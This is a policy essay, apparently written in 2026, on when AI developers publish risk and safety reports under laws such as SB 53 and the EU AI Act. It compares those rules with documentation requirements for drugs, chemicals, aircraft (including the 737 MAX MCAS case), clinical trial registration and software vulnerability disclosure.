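These are calendar days, and METR may have worked on only some of them. The reviews also differ in kind. For the first, METR (2026) examined the original report and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. The second was METR's own assessment, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

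A review can be out of date when it appears. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. As the review states, that conclusion was about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had given partners the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April.

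The wait could be longer if Anthropic releases a model the day after the cut-off date for a risk report. If the next cut-off comes six months later, the report takes 30 days to appear, as the August one did, and METR needs another 67 days, outsiders would get METR's opinion about nine months after the release. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have released roughly nine more models by then.

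METR nevertheless argues in a June progress report that periodic assessments of a company are a much more promising way to judge misalignment than what it describes as the current standard, assessing a single model when it goes public. That seems right for risks that build up inside a company, such as weak monitoring or a growing dependence on AI researchers. But a hospital choosing a model in March needs a report by then, so periodic reports are a useful addition to launch reports but a poor replacement for them.

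### Whether reports became faster after January 2026

If SB 53 worked as intended, publication lags should have fallen after it took effect. Of the twelve releases compared earlier, six are from 2025 and six are from 2026.

| Year | Lags in days, shortest first | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0, 0, 22, 23, 42 at most, never published | 22.5 |
| 2026 | 0, 0, 0, 6, 13 at most, 20 | 3 |

The 2025 median counts the missing report for GPT-4.1 as the longest delay. The improvement looks large, but with only six releases a year, it could be due to chance. There are 924 ways to divide the twelve releases into two groups of six. When the releases are ranked by delay, the group assigned to 2025 is at least as slow as the real one in 77 of those divisions, or about 8%. This uses the longest possible delay for Grok 4, 42 days. If xAI published its first card after nine days instead, the figure rises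 to 14%.

The fall could be due to chance, though probably not entirely. A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that the twelve releases were not chosen at random. Dating the report for every flagship release in both years would give a far better answer.

Even a clear fall in delays wouldn't show that SB 53 caused it, since criticism and practice may also have made companies faster. Google promptly published its card for Gemini 3 Pro before the law took effect, though after the EU's rules began to apply. Three of the six reports in 2026 still came after the first outside use. Some of those releases may have complied with the law, either through a shorter document, such as Meta's launch-day post about Muse Spark, or because the model was below the threshold. A more convincing test would compare models just above the 10²⁶ threshold with models just below it, but developers would first have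 to disclose how much computing power they used.

### Whether these duties keep models from users

Companies often object that reporting and testing rules will delay useful products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, is the best evidence on this so far. It examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all. This happened to 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), so a model affected in both places seems to count twice.

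GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. That supports the objection in general, but the regulation was mostly data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers inferred all these causes from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator.

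The delays have also become rarer. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU, but none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release from either market between January and May 2026. Europeans have seldom had to wait for the best model. The longest such wait was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which was then the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index. Software developers in the EU could use the model from the start.

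This doesn't prove that reporting deadlines are harmless. The study ended before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, and companies may become more cautious now that they risk fines. The study also measures delay relative to the US. If a company postponed a launch everywhere to finish the report that California requires, Europeans and Americans would wait equally long and the study would record no delay.

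The requirements suggest that compliance should usually delay a launch only slightly. A developer that has finished its tests can publish SB 53's summaries on launch day, and the EU allows 15 more business days for the details. Longer testing would add more delay. A company that moved from one week of evaluation to the EU's suggested 20 business days, without starting earlier, would launch three weeks later. So far, though, the clearest delays of 2026 have come from the US government's security concerns, which held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models after their release. Neither intervention required anyone to publish a report.

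## Fields where a product cannot be sold without its documents

Under the AI laws that apply in 2026, a developer can write its own report and release the model the same day without anyone approving either. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it together with its label, the document that tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what harm it can do. Laws on chemicals and aircraft also make documents a condition of sale, but they differ in who checks the documents and how carefully.

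### Medicines

A drug company designs and pays for its own trials. It sends the results to the FDA, which can refuse to start a review if the application is too incomplete. The reviewers then either approve the drug or list problems for the company to fix before another round of review. The official approval time includes every round and the months the company spends fixing problems between rounds.

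A drug's label comes out with the drug, so its publication lag, measured as it is for an AI report, is zero. The delay comes before the release, while patients wait for a drug that may help them. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, put the median approval time in 1993 at about 27 months for standard drugs, those the FDA doesn't expect to be significantly better than existing treatments.

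Congress tried to shorten the wait with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies would pay the FDA fees in exchange for faster reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains that the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and that they had to add to its existing funds for that work. Companies paid when they applied, and usually also every year for their factories and for drugs without generic competitors.

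| | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff reviewing drugs and biological products | About 1,300 | About 2,300 |
| Share of review spending paid for by fees | 7% | Nearly 50% |
| Median approval time for standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |

The FDA spent $825 million in fees over those nine years. GAO credited the money with bringing drugs to patients sooner, but the gains were uneven. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. For biological products, such as vaccines, it varied between 12 and 32 months with no clear trend.

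GAO's comparison also starts in the programme's first year, so it can't show whether approvals were already getting faster. A study in *Health Affairs* concluded that the fee programme had not affected approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). Both findings could be right if extra reviewers shorten the wait no matter who pays them. In that case, a government that wanted quick reviews of AI models would need to hire enough reviewers but wouldn't have to charge developers.

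Faster drug reviews meant a heavier workload for the FDA's reviewers, and GAO thought this might be contributing to less training and more resignations. To keep collecting fees, the agency also had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and food safety and medical devices got a smaller share of the budget.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In return for the fees, the FDA accepted target dates. It aimed to decide on priority drugs, those likely to be a significant improvement, within six months. For standard drugs, the target was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but missing too many could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

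*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined how this pressure affected safety. It compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a label. In the original paper, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

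The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" boxed warnings but found that the FDA's records were missing some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance alone would produce a difference that large well under 1% of the time. But the result depends heavily on which group a few disputed drugs belong in. If three of the 13 had been approved at some other time and belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 9% of the time.

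A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining when 1,034 drugs were approved. Under the 12-month deadline, approvals bunched in the twelfth month. When the deadline moved to 10 months, approvals in the tenth month became much more likely than before. Approvals had not bunched this way before the fee programme, and it's hard to think of anything except the deadline that would have moved the bunching.

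They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They controlled for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

One possible reason is that the FDA had to rush the last stage of the review, when it settles the label and the plan for managing risks. Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this in records of the FDA's advisory committees. If they are right, the deadline harmed the document that the rule exists to produce. But difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, and they might have had more safety problems even if the FDA had unlimited time.

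Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the 2012 study had left out obvious alternative explanations of this kind and still contained clear errors. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so both sides had been in this dispute before. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals, but only suggestive evidence that they made the drugs less safe. A regulator would be unwise either to dismiss the safety evidence or to quote the odds as settled.

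### What an approved label can miss

Careful reviewers can't find harm that the trials were too small to reveal. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug Rezulin in trials before the FDA approved it in January 1997. None of them died of liver failure, though blood tests suggested liver injury in about 2%. By the 3/n rule, zero deaths among 2,500 patients are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 800, or some 1,200 deaths per million patients. Reports of fatal liver failure came after approval, and the drug left the market in March 2000.

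Rezulin was one of several withdrawals. Of the drugs approved from 1997 to 2000, 5.34% had been withdrawn for safety reasons by the time of GAO's report, up from 1.56% of those approved in the previous four years. The FDA objected that four-year rates were unreliable because there were so few withdrawals. The rates for the eight years before and after the 1992 Act were closer, at 3.10% and 3.47%, which supports its objection. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, about a third of the new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later required significant safety action, most often a boxed warning.

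For the programme's first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on some of its monitoring for such problems. Congress had funded faster approval but given less attention to what doctors would learn afterwards. From 2002 the FDA could use fees for more of this monitoring, and it planned to spend about $71 million on it over five years.

One problem with applying drug approval to AI is the length of the review. At its pace in the first half of 2026, a company such as Anthropic would have about 15 newer models ready by the end of a median review of 14 months. Either most of them would never reach customers, or the regulator would need a much shorter review for small changes.

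A pill is also easier to describe than an AI model because its active ingredient stays the same for years after approval. The company must apply to the FDA again to sell it for a new disease, at a new dose or to a different group of patients, and must notify the agency before making certain manufacturing changes. The label therefore still matches what is in the bottle, whereas a hospital that requests an AI model by an alias may get a different model from one day to the next.

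Reviewers also broadly agree that the way to test a drug is to give it to some patients, give a placebo or an older treatment to others, and compare the results. This can take years, but the method doesn't become outdated as AI benchmarks do. An AI regulator modeled on the FDA would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence before it could reject a model for lacking it.

### Chemicals already on the shelf

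Industrial chemicals have had much less testing than drugs. In 1984 a National Academies committee compared several groups of substances and found that industrial chemicals had the least data on health hazards. Drugs and their inactive ingredients had the most, but even in that group only about 18% of the substances had enough data for a complete health hazard assessment.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemicals already in use stay on sale. There were about 62,000 of them when the Environmental Protection Agency began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

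To require a test, the EPA had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It also had to show that the existing data were insufficient and that a test was necessary. The agency often needed data on a chemical before it could require more, and it had to build the case at its own expense, while a company that had never tested its product could keep selling it.

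The rules for new chemicals were only a little stricter. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production and submit any test results it had, but it didn't have to run any tests. The Los Angeles Times (2005), citing GAO's findings, reported that companies had supplied health data for about 15% of new chemicals over 30 years. For the rest, the EPA estimated the danger by comparing the chemicals' structures with those of tested chemicals. The EPA thought this method was more likely to produce false alarms than to miss hazards, but GAO warned that it wasn't always accurate.

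As a result, in 1998 the EPA found no toxicity information for 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts, and a full set of basic data for only 7%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps*. The agency then asked the industry to supply the missing data voluntarily. Companies began to supply data on about 2,800 chemicals, but nobody agreed to test another 300. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks*, the programme was still struggling to finish more than two and a half years after its 2004 deadline for final data.

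In 2016 Congress changed the law to let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk, and to require the agency to decide on every new chemical before production began.

### "No data, no market" in the EU

The EU had already moved the burden to the companies. Its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, covers chemicals made or imported in amounts above one tonne a year (Springer, Müller and colleagues, *REACH Compliance*, 2017). A company can sell such a chemical only after registering it and supplying the required safety information, according to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The company pays for the evidence and must supply more of it for larger quantities.

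| | US before the 2016 reform | EU under REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | Could stay on sale without new data | Companies had to register them by 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on quantity |
| New chemicals | 90 days' notice, with any existing data | Registration with the required data before sale |
| Who had to make the case | The EPA, for each test it wanted | The company |
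| Result | Required tests for fewer than 200 of 62,000 older chemicals | About 21,500 registered substances by the last deadline |

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the US figure counts chemicals for which the EPA compelled companies to run tests, while a European registration can rely on old studies or on data about a similar substance. Still, REACH obtained at least some information on far more chemicals. It did so without interrupting supply, because companies could keep selling older chemicals until their deadlines. For those chemicals, REACH set an end date for a delay that had already lasted decades. It required the information before the first sale only for new chemicals.

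Many of the registrations were incomplete. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) checked 1,814 registration dossiers for substances sold in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. Of these, 58% failed at least one requirement. Another 42% had no clear failure, but at least one part was too complicated to judge in a quick check. Only one dossier passed on every point.

One in 1,814 sounds like near-total failure, but the figure partly reflects how many things a dossier had to get right. A later German study of substances sold in smaller quantities, summarised in Food Packaging Forum's *UBA*, scored each type of information separately. On average 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% did not and 31% were unclear. Suppose that each of the eight kinds of toxicity and environmental data had a 45% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that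 a whole dossier would pass is:

0.45⁸ ≈ 0.0017

That is about 1 in 600, even though nearly half of the individual entries are good. Real entries aren't independent, since a careful company probably does well on all of them, but the calculation shows why counting only perfect dossiers is a harsh test. Most of the failing dossiers in the 2015 study lacked adequate information on only one or two points. BfR also noted that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the register, saw no need to request more data for roughly a third of the dossiers it reviewed itself.

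The failures were still serious. Germany's environment agency (UBA, 2015) reported that 27% of the dossiers fell short on two or more requirements. One common failure was testing a material that didn't match the substance being registered. The developer of Tern, the hypothetical AI model, did much the same when it published an outside tester's results for checkpoint A and sold checkpoint B. Unless someone checks what was tested, a company can appear to comply with a rule requiring test results by submitting results for something else.

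At first ECHA had to check only 5% of dossiers, so companies could meet the deadline with weak data and have a good chance of not being checked. ECHA has since greatly expanded its checks. Over its latest five-year reporting period it evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions requesting 6,693 further items of information, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. Its checks have now covered 34.5% of substances sold in quantities above 100 tonnes. The quality of dossiers has improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, but many substances still await a full evaluation. Some of the delay that REACH was meant to remove now occurs after registration instead.

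Of the systems described here, REACH most resembles California's AI law. Under both, a company can sell its product once it has written the document, and an official may or may not examine the contents later. The German results suggest what to expect from an AI law under which regulators check whether a report exists but seldom check what is in it. They also suggest that regulators who can't read every report in full could make a fairly easy improvement by checking whether the tested version is the one on sale.

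Unlike an AI model, a chemical such as benzene doesn't change after registration, but its use can. Under the old US law, a company gave the EPA estimates of how much of a chemical it would produce and for what purpose. Those estimates could become badly wrong once production began, and the company didn't have to correct them unless the EPA had made a special rule for that chemical. An AI company creates a similar problem when it connects a documented model to payment software, because the documentation may not cover that use.

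Chemical companies also have accepted tests. International guidelines describe how to check whether a substance damages genes or builds up in fish, so the German researchers could fail studies that hadn't followed the right method. An AI regulator could also flag a missing test, but it would find it harder to reject a poor one because there are few agreed methods to judge it against.

### Aircraft and the missing page on MCAS

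The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it with passengers. Each aeroplane must come with a flight manual that gives its limits, its procedures and any other handling information pilots need to fly safely. The manufacturer must also supply maintenance instructions. These can be unfinished when the FAA certifies the design, but the manufacturer must complete them before the first delivery or the first certificate for an individual aircraft, whichever is later. This deadline is sensible because nobody needs the instructions until there is an aeroplane to maintain.

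The manufacturer pays for the analysis and test flights. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees carry out many of the checks on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to do them all. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. Pilots still had no description of MCAS, the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

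Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS was originally designed to work only in unusual high-speed conditions, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. It relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could set it off repeatedly.

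In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to agree to leave MCAS out of the crew manual. The group agreed, but it knew only about the original version of the system. The manual that airlines received listed the abbreviation in a glossary but did not explain what the system did. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aeroplane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

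On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia after MCAS had repeatedly forced its nose down, and all 189 people on board died. Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and the procedure to use but didn't name MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, nearly 18 months after the first passenger flight. The required manuals had all arrived on time, but without the information pilots most needed.

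The corrected manual did not prevent a second crash, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down and killed 157 people. Its crew knew of the new procedure and switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better documents would have improved both crews' chances, but the aircraft also needed a safer design. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

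Boeing also had evidence that it failed to pass on. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

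Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and must report later changes that make this information wrong. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe such systems and explain what to do if they malfunction. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also gives the FAA more control over the employees who do checks on its behalf.

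The duty to report changes addresses the most important weakness in 2016, when officials relied on an older design to approve a manual. A similar rule would be useful for AI. If a developer made a model more autonomous after an outside tester had finished, it would have to tell the tester and correct the report before the release. The maximum penalty per violation is the same as in California's AI law, but the FAA can also refuse to certify the aircraft, and California has no such power over AI models.

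Once in service, an airliner is much easier to keep track of than an AI model. Manufacturers need approval for significant design changes, and airlines keep records of the parts and software in each aeroplane, so an investigator can find out which version of MCAS a particular aircraft had on a particular day. A hospital investigating a bad summary from an AI model often couldn't find out which version of the model wrote it.

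Aviation also has well-established tests, from flights at the edge of a stall to calculations of how often a part may fail. They were of limited help with MCAS because the result depended on an assumption about how fast a surprised crew would understand what was happening. AI developers make the same kind of assumption when they count on a doctor to notice a wrong summary. If the developer reported the assumption and how it had been tested, the hospital could check whether it held for its own staff.

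## Fields where reports are due by a deadline

Some fields let people start the work, or even sell the product, before they publish the required reports, but set a deadline for publishing them. Drug and aircraft makers, by contrast, have to finish their documents before they can sell anything. A deadline would suit AI companies because they wouldn't have to wait months for a reviewer, but it helps only if people meet it. The share who have done so ranges from nearly everyone in some fields to fewer than half in others.

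### Registering a trial before a journal will publish it

Researchers and companies are less likely to publish a clinical trial that found no benefit, so doctors who rely on journals get too favourable a picture of many treatments. A public register reveals the gaps because anyone can look up a trial that started and ask what happened to it. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, opened in 2000, but the law that required it covered only certain trials for serious or life-threatening conditions.

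In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals, which include several leading ones, would stop publishing unregistered trials. The register had to belong to a non-profit organisation and be free to search, and at the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an article about the committee. From July 2005 researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

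Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the deadline. The table shows trials that tested a treatment.

| Who registered the trials | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
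| Total | 11,025 | 19,355 |

The number of studies on the register, including those that only observe patients, grew by 73% in less than five months. The study had no comparison group, but there is good evidence that the journals caused the increase. Registrations peaked in the weeks around 13 September. US law didn't require companies to register 45% of the trials they added, compared with 4% before. By October, 59% of the universities and foundations on the register were outside the US.

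Part of the increase could happen only once, because it came from trials that were already running when the deadline arrived. Japan's register had a similar peak in September 2005 and then received fewer than 40 trials a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Some researchers also kept publishing trials they hadn't registered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten high-impact journals were unregistered, though some of those journals may not have adopted the rule.

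The new entries varied in quality. In May, Merck had given vague descriptions such as "investigational drug" in 91% of its entries, and by October it had replaced nearly all of them with a drug name or serial number. But the register made the field for the main outcome optional, and companies left it blank in 24% of the trials they added. Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239. Without that entry, a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

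### Posting results within a year

A 2007 US law required the results of many clinical trials to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The rule that settled which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018, and the FDA could fine those who missed the deadline more than $10,000 a day.

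*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Researchers had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and on time or late for 63.8%. The median time to report was 424 days, about two months over the limit. Trials run by the US government had the lowest proportion on time, at 31.4%. The overall proportion on time stopped rising in July 2018.

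The deadline did have some effect, because researchers posted many more results as it approached. The study also looked only at the register, so some of the missing results may have been in journals. But the FDA (2026) still found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline. The 2019 study's figure was 36.2%, but the two analyses used different methods, and the FDA's figure doesn't show how many of the posted results were late.

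On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had rarely gone further. By April it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA's public list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine against any of the eight. In October the agency sent two more letters, to Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026).

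Even if the FDA sent far more notices, the procedure would do little to get results posted on time. The agency first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can fine the recipient only if the problem remains uncorrected 30 days after the formal notice. A company that is a year late could in theory owe more than $3.6 million, but it can wait for the formal notice, post the results and pay nothing. The notices do seem to work once they are sent. The campaign group UAEM found that formal notices had usually led to compliance, though the FDA had sent only five at the time.

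### Why the journals had more influence than the fines

An editor can enforce the registration rule by checking that a paper has a registration number and that the date is early enough. The journal doesn't need investigators or lawyers, and the people who want the paper published face the penalty before publication. By the time results are due on ClinicalTrials.gov, however, a company may have dropped the drug and a researcher may have moved to another university, so neither has much to gain from posting them.

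Registration is also much less work, since it involves describing a plan, while reporting results means analysing data and passing the register's quality checks. This makes the comparison unfair to the law. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* comes closer to a fair comparison, because it covers two ways of reporting results that both require analysing the data. Of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, 69% had results in a journal article but only 46% had them in the register. Some of those trials weren't covered by the law, however, so the gap doesn't measure disobedience.

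People disagree about why trial results go unreported. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA rules, think missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility are more common causes. The 2019 figures mostly support the lawyers. Sponsors with many trials, who presumably have staff for this work, were far more likely to report on time than those with few. The government, which has no share price to protect, had the worst record of reporting on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies' results were more likely than others' to remain unreported, as one would expect if some companies were hiding bad results.

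A reminder helps a university that has forgotten to report a trial, but a company that wants to hide a failed trial needs a stronger reason to publish. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) argued for public audits and for holding individuals accountable, which could help in both cases.

### Drugs approved before the final evidence

The FDA can approve some drugs for serious diseases early, based on a sign that they will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. A company given this accelerated approval must run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw its approval.

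This threat was weaker than it sounds, because withdrawing a drug already on sale takes it away from patients who may have no good alternative. More than a year after approval, some companies had not finished designing their trial or enrolled any patients, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*. Recruitment probably gets harder after approval, since patients who can already get the drug have little reason to risk being given a placebo.

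In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Under the agency's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial counts as under way only if the company has begun enrolling patients and set a suitable completion date, among other things, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?*.

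In March 2024 the FDA rejected odronextamab, a drug from Regeneron, citing enrolment in the confirmatory trials. A Regeneron executive complained that nobody had defined "well underway". Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of cancer drugs, had said that he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a drug that appeared safe and effective (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*). If the drug works, that policy makes patients wait longer for it.

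It is too early to judge whether the reform gets evidence to doctors sooner. Confirmatory trials take years, and a trial that starts on time can still finish late. One refusal shows that the FDA is willing to use the power, but not how the power affects other companies.

Follow-up studies also run late for drugs that got ordinary approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found hundreds of required studies behind schedule and describes the case of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 and required a long study of its safety risks, including liver damage. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

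A study in *JAMA Network Open* seems to contradict this. It found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and had published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study* (July 2026). Both findings could be right, because a study that finishes four years late counts as behind schedule in one analysis until it ends, and as complete in the other. Eventual completion would not have helped a doctor prescribing Tavneos in 2024.

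### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014, looks for security flaws in software from Google and other companies. When it finds one, it sends the details to the company or open-source project responsible, which then has 90 days to release a fix to users. If it meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out. Otherwise the team publishes them on day 90, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page that the team has since updated.

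The team doesn't need a court or a regulator to enforce this. It already has the information that the company wants kept secret, and it only has to carry out its threat. In its first four and a half years or so, it reported 1,434 flaws whose outcomes AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* sets out:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,224 | 85.4% |
| Fixed in a 14-day extension for companies about to release a fix | 174 | 12.1% |
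| Published without a fix | 36 | 2.5% |

Google's figure of 97.5% of flaws fixed "under deadline" includes those fixed during the extension. Even without them, the share fixed on time is twice the share of trials reported on time under the clinical trials law, though fixing a flaw is a very different task from reporting a trial.

The average repair time also fell, from 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, according to Vumetric's *Google Project Zero* (2022), which summarises the team's own figures. But the 90-day limit was in force in both years, so it can't by itself explain the change. Schoen (2022), who published the figures for Project Zero, warned that the samples were small and that researchers' choice of targets could shift the averages. There was also no randomised comparison of companies with and without a deadline. AskWoody points out that Google also sells software and has an interest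 in showing that its policy works.

The main objection is that publication helps attackers. For the 36 unfixed flaws, it gave criminals a technical description when users had no fix to install. Even when a fix exists, many organisations take weeks to install it, and attackers can use a detailed report to break into those that haven't. Project Zero partly accepted this in 2021, when it added the 30-day wait between the fix and the details (ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*). But an attacker may find the flaw independently, and a company that faces no deadline can leave its users exposed indefinitely. The figures on repair times don't include how many people were attacked as a result of publication, so they can't settle the matter.

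In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists before releasing the details (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the company or project, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Anyone can now see which companies and projects face a deadline, while an attacker learns little beyond which product to examine. The security expert Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

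### A database that couldn't keep up

Once someone publishes a flaw, security staff need to know how serious it is and which versions of a product it affects. Many get this information from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST analysts add it to each new record, and until early 2024 they generally kept up.

In February 2024 the analysts' contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog grew instead, from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

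The obvious explanation is that NIST had too few analysts for the number of flaws. The Inspector General's figures suggest that in 2024 this was only partly true. To meet its September target, NIST had to process about 6,200 flaws a month. Clearing 13,000 old ones in four months accounts for 3,250 of those, which leaves about 2,950 new ones. A fully trained team working on nothing else could have handled about 5,300 a month, so it would have cleared the backlog in:

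13,000 ÷ (5,300 − 2,950) ≈ 5.5 months

The work would have been finished around mid-November, six or seven weeks late. But NIST didn't have a fully trained team until November, and it also gave the analysts other work. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor couldn't compete for the renewal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had stopped paying about half of the database's budget, and the manager responsible didn't ask for more money. That agency then started a similar service of its own, and the two duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

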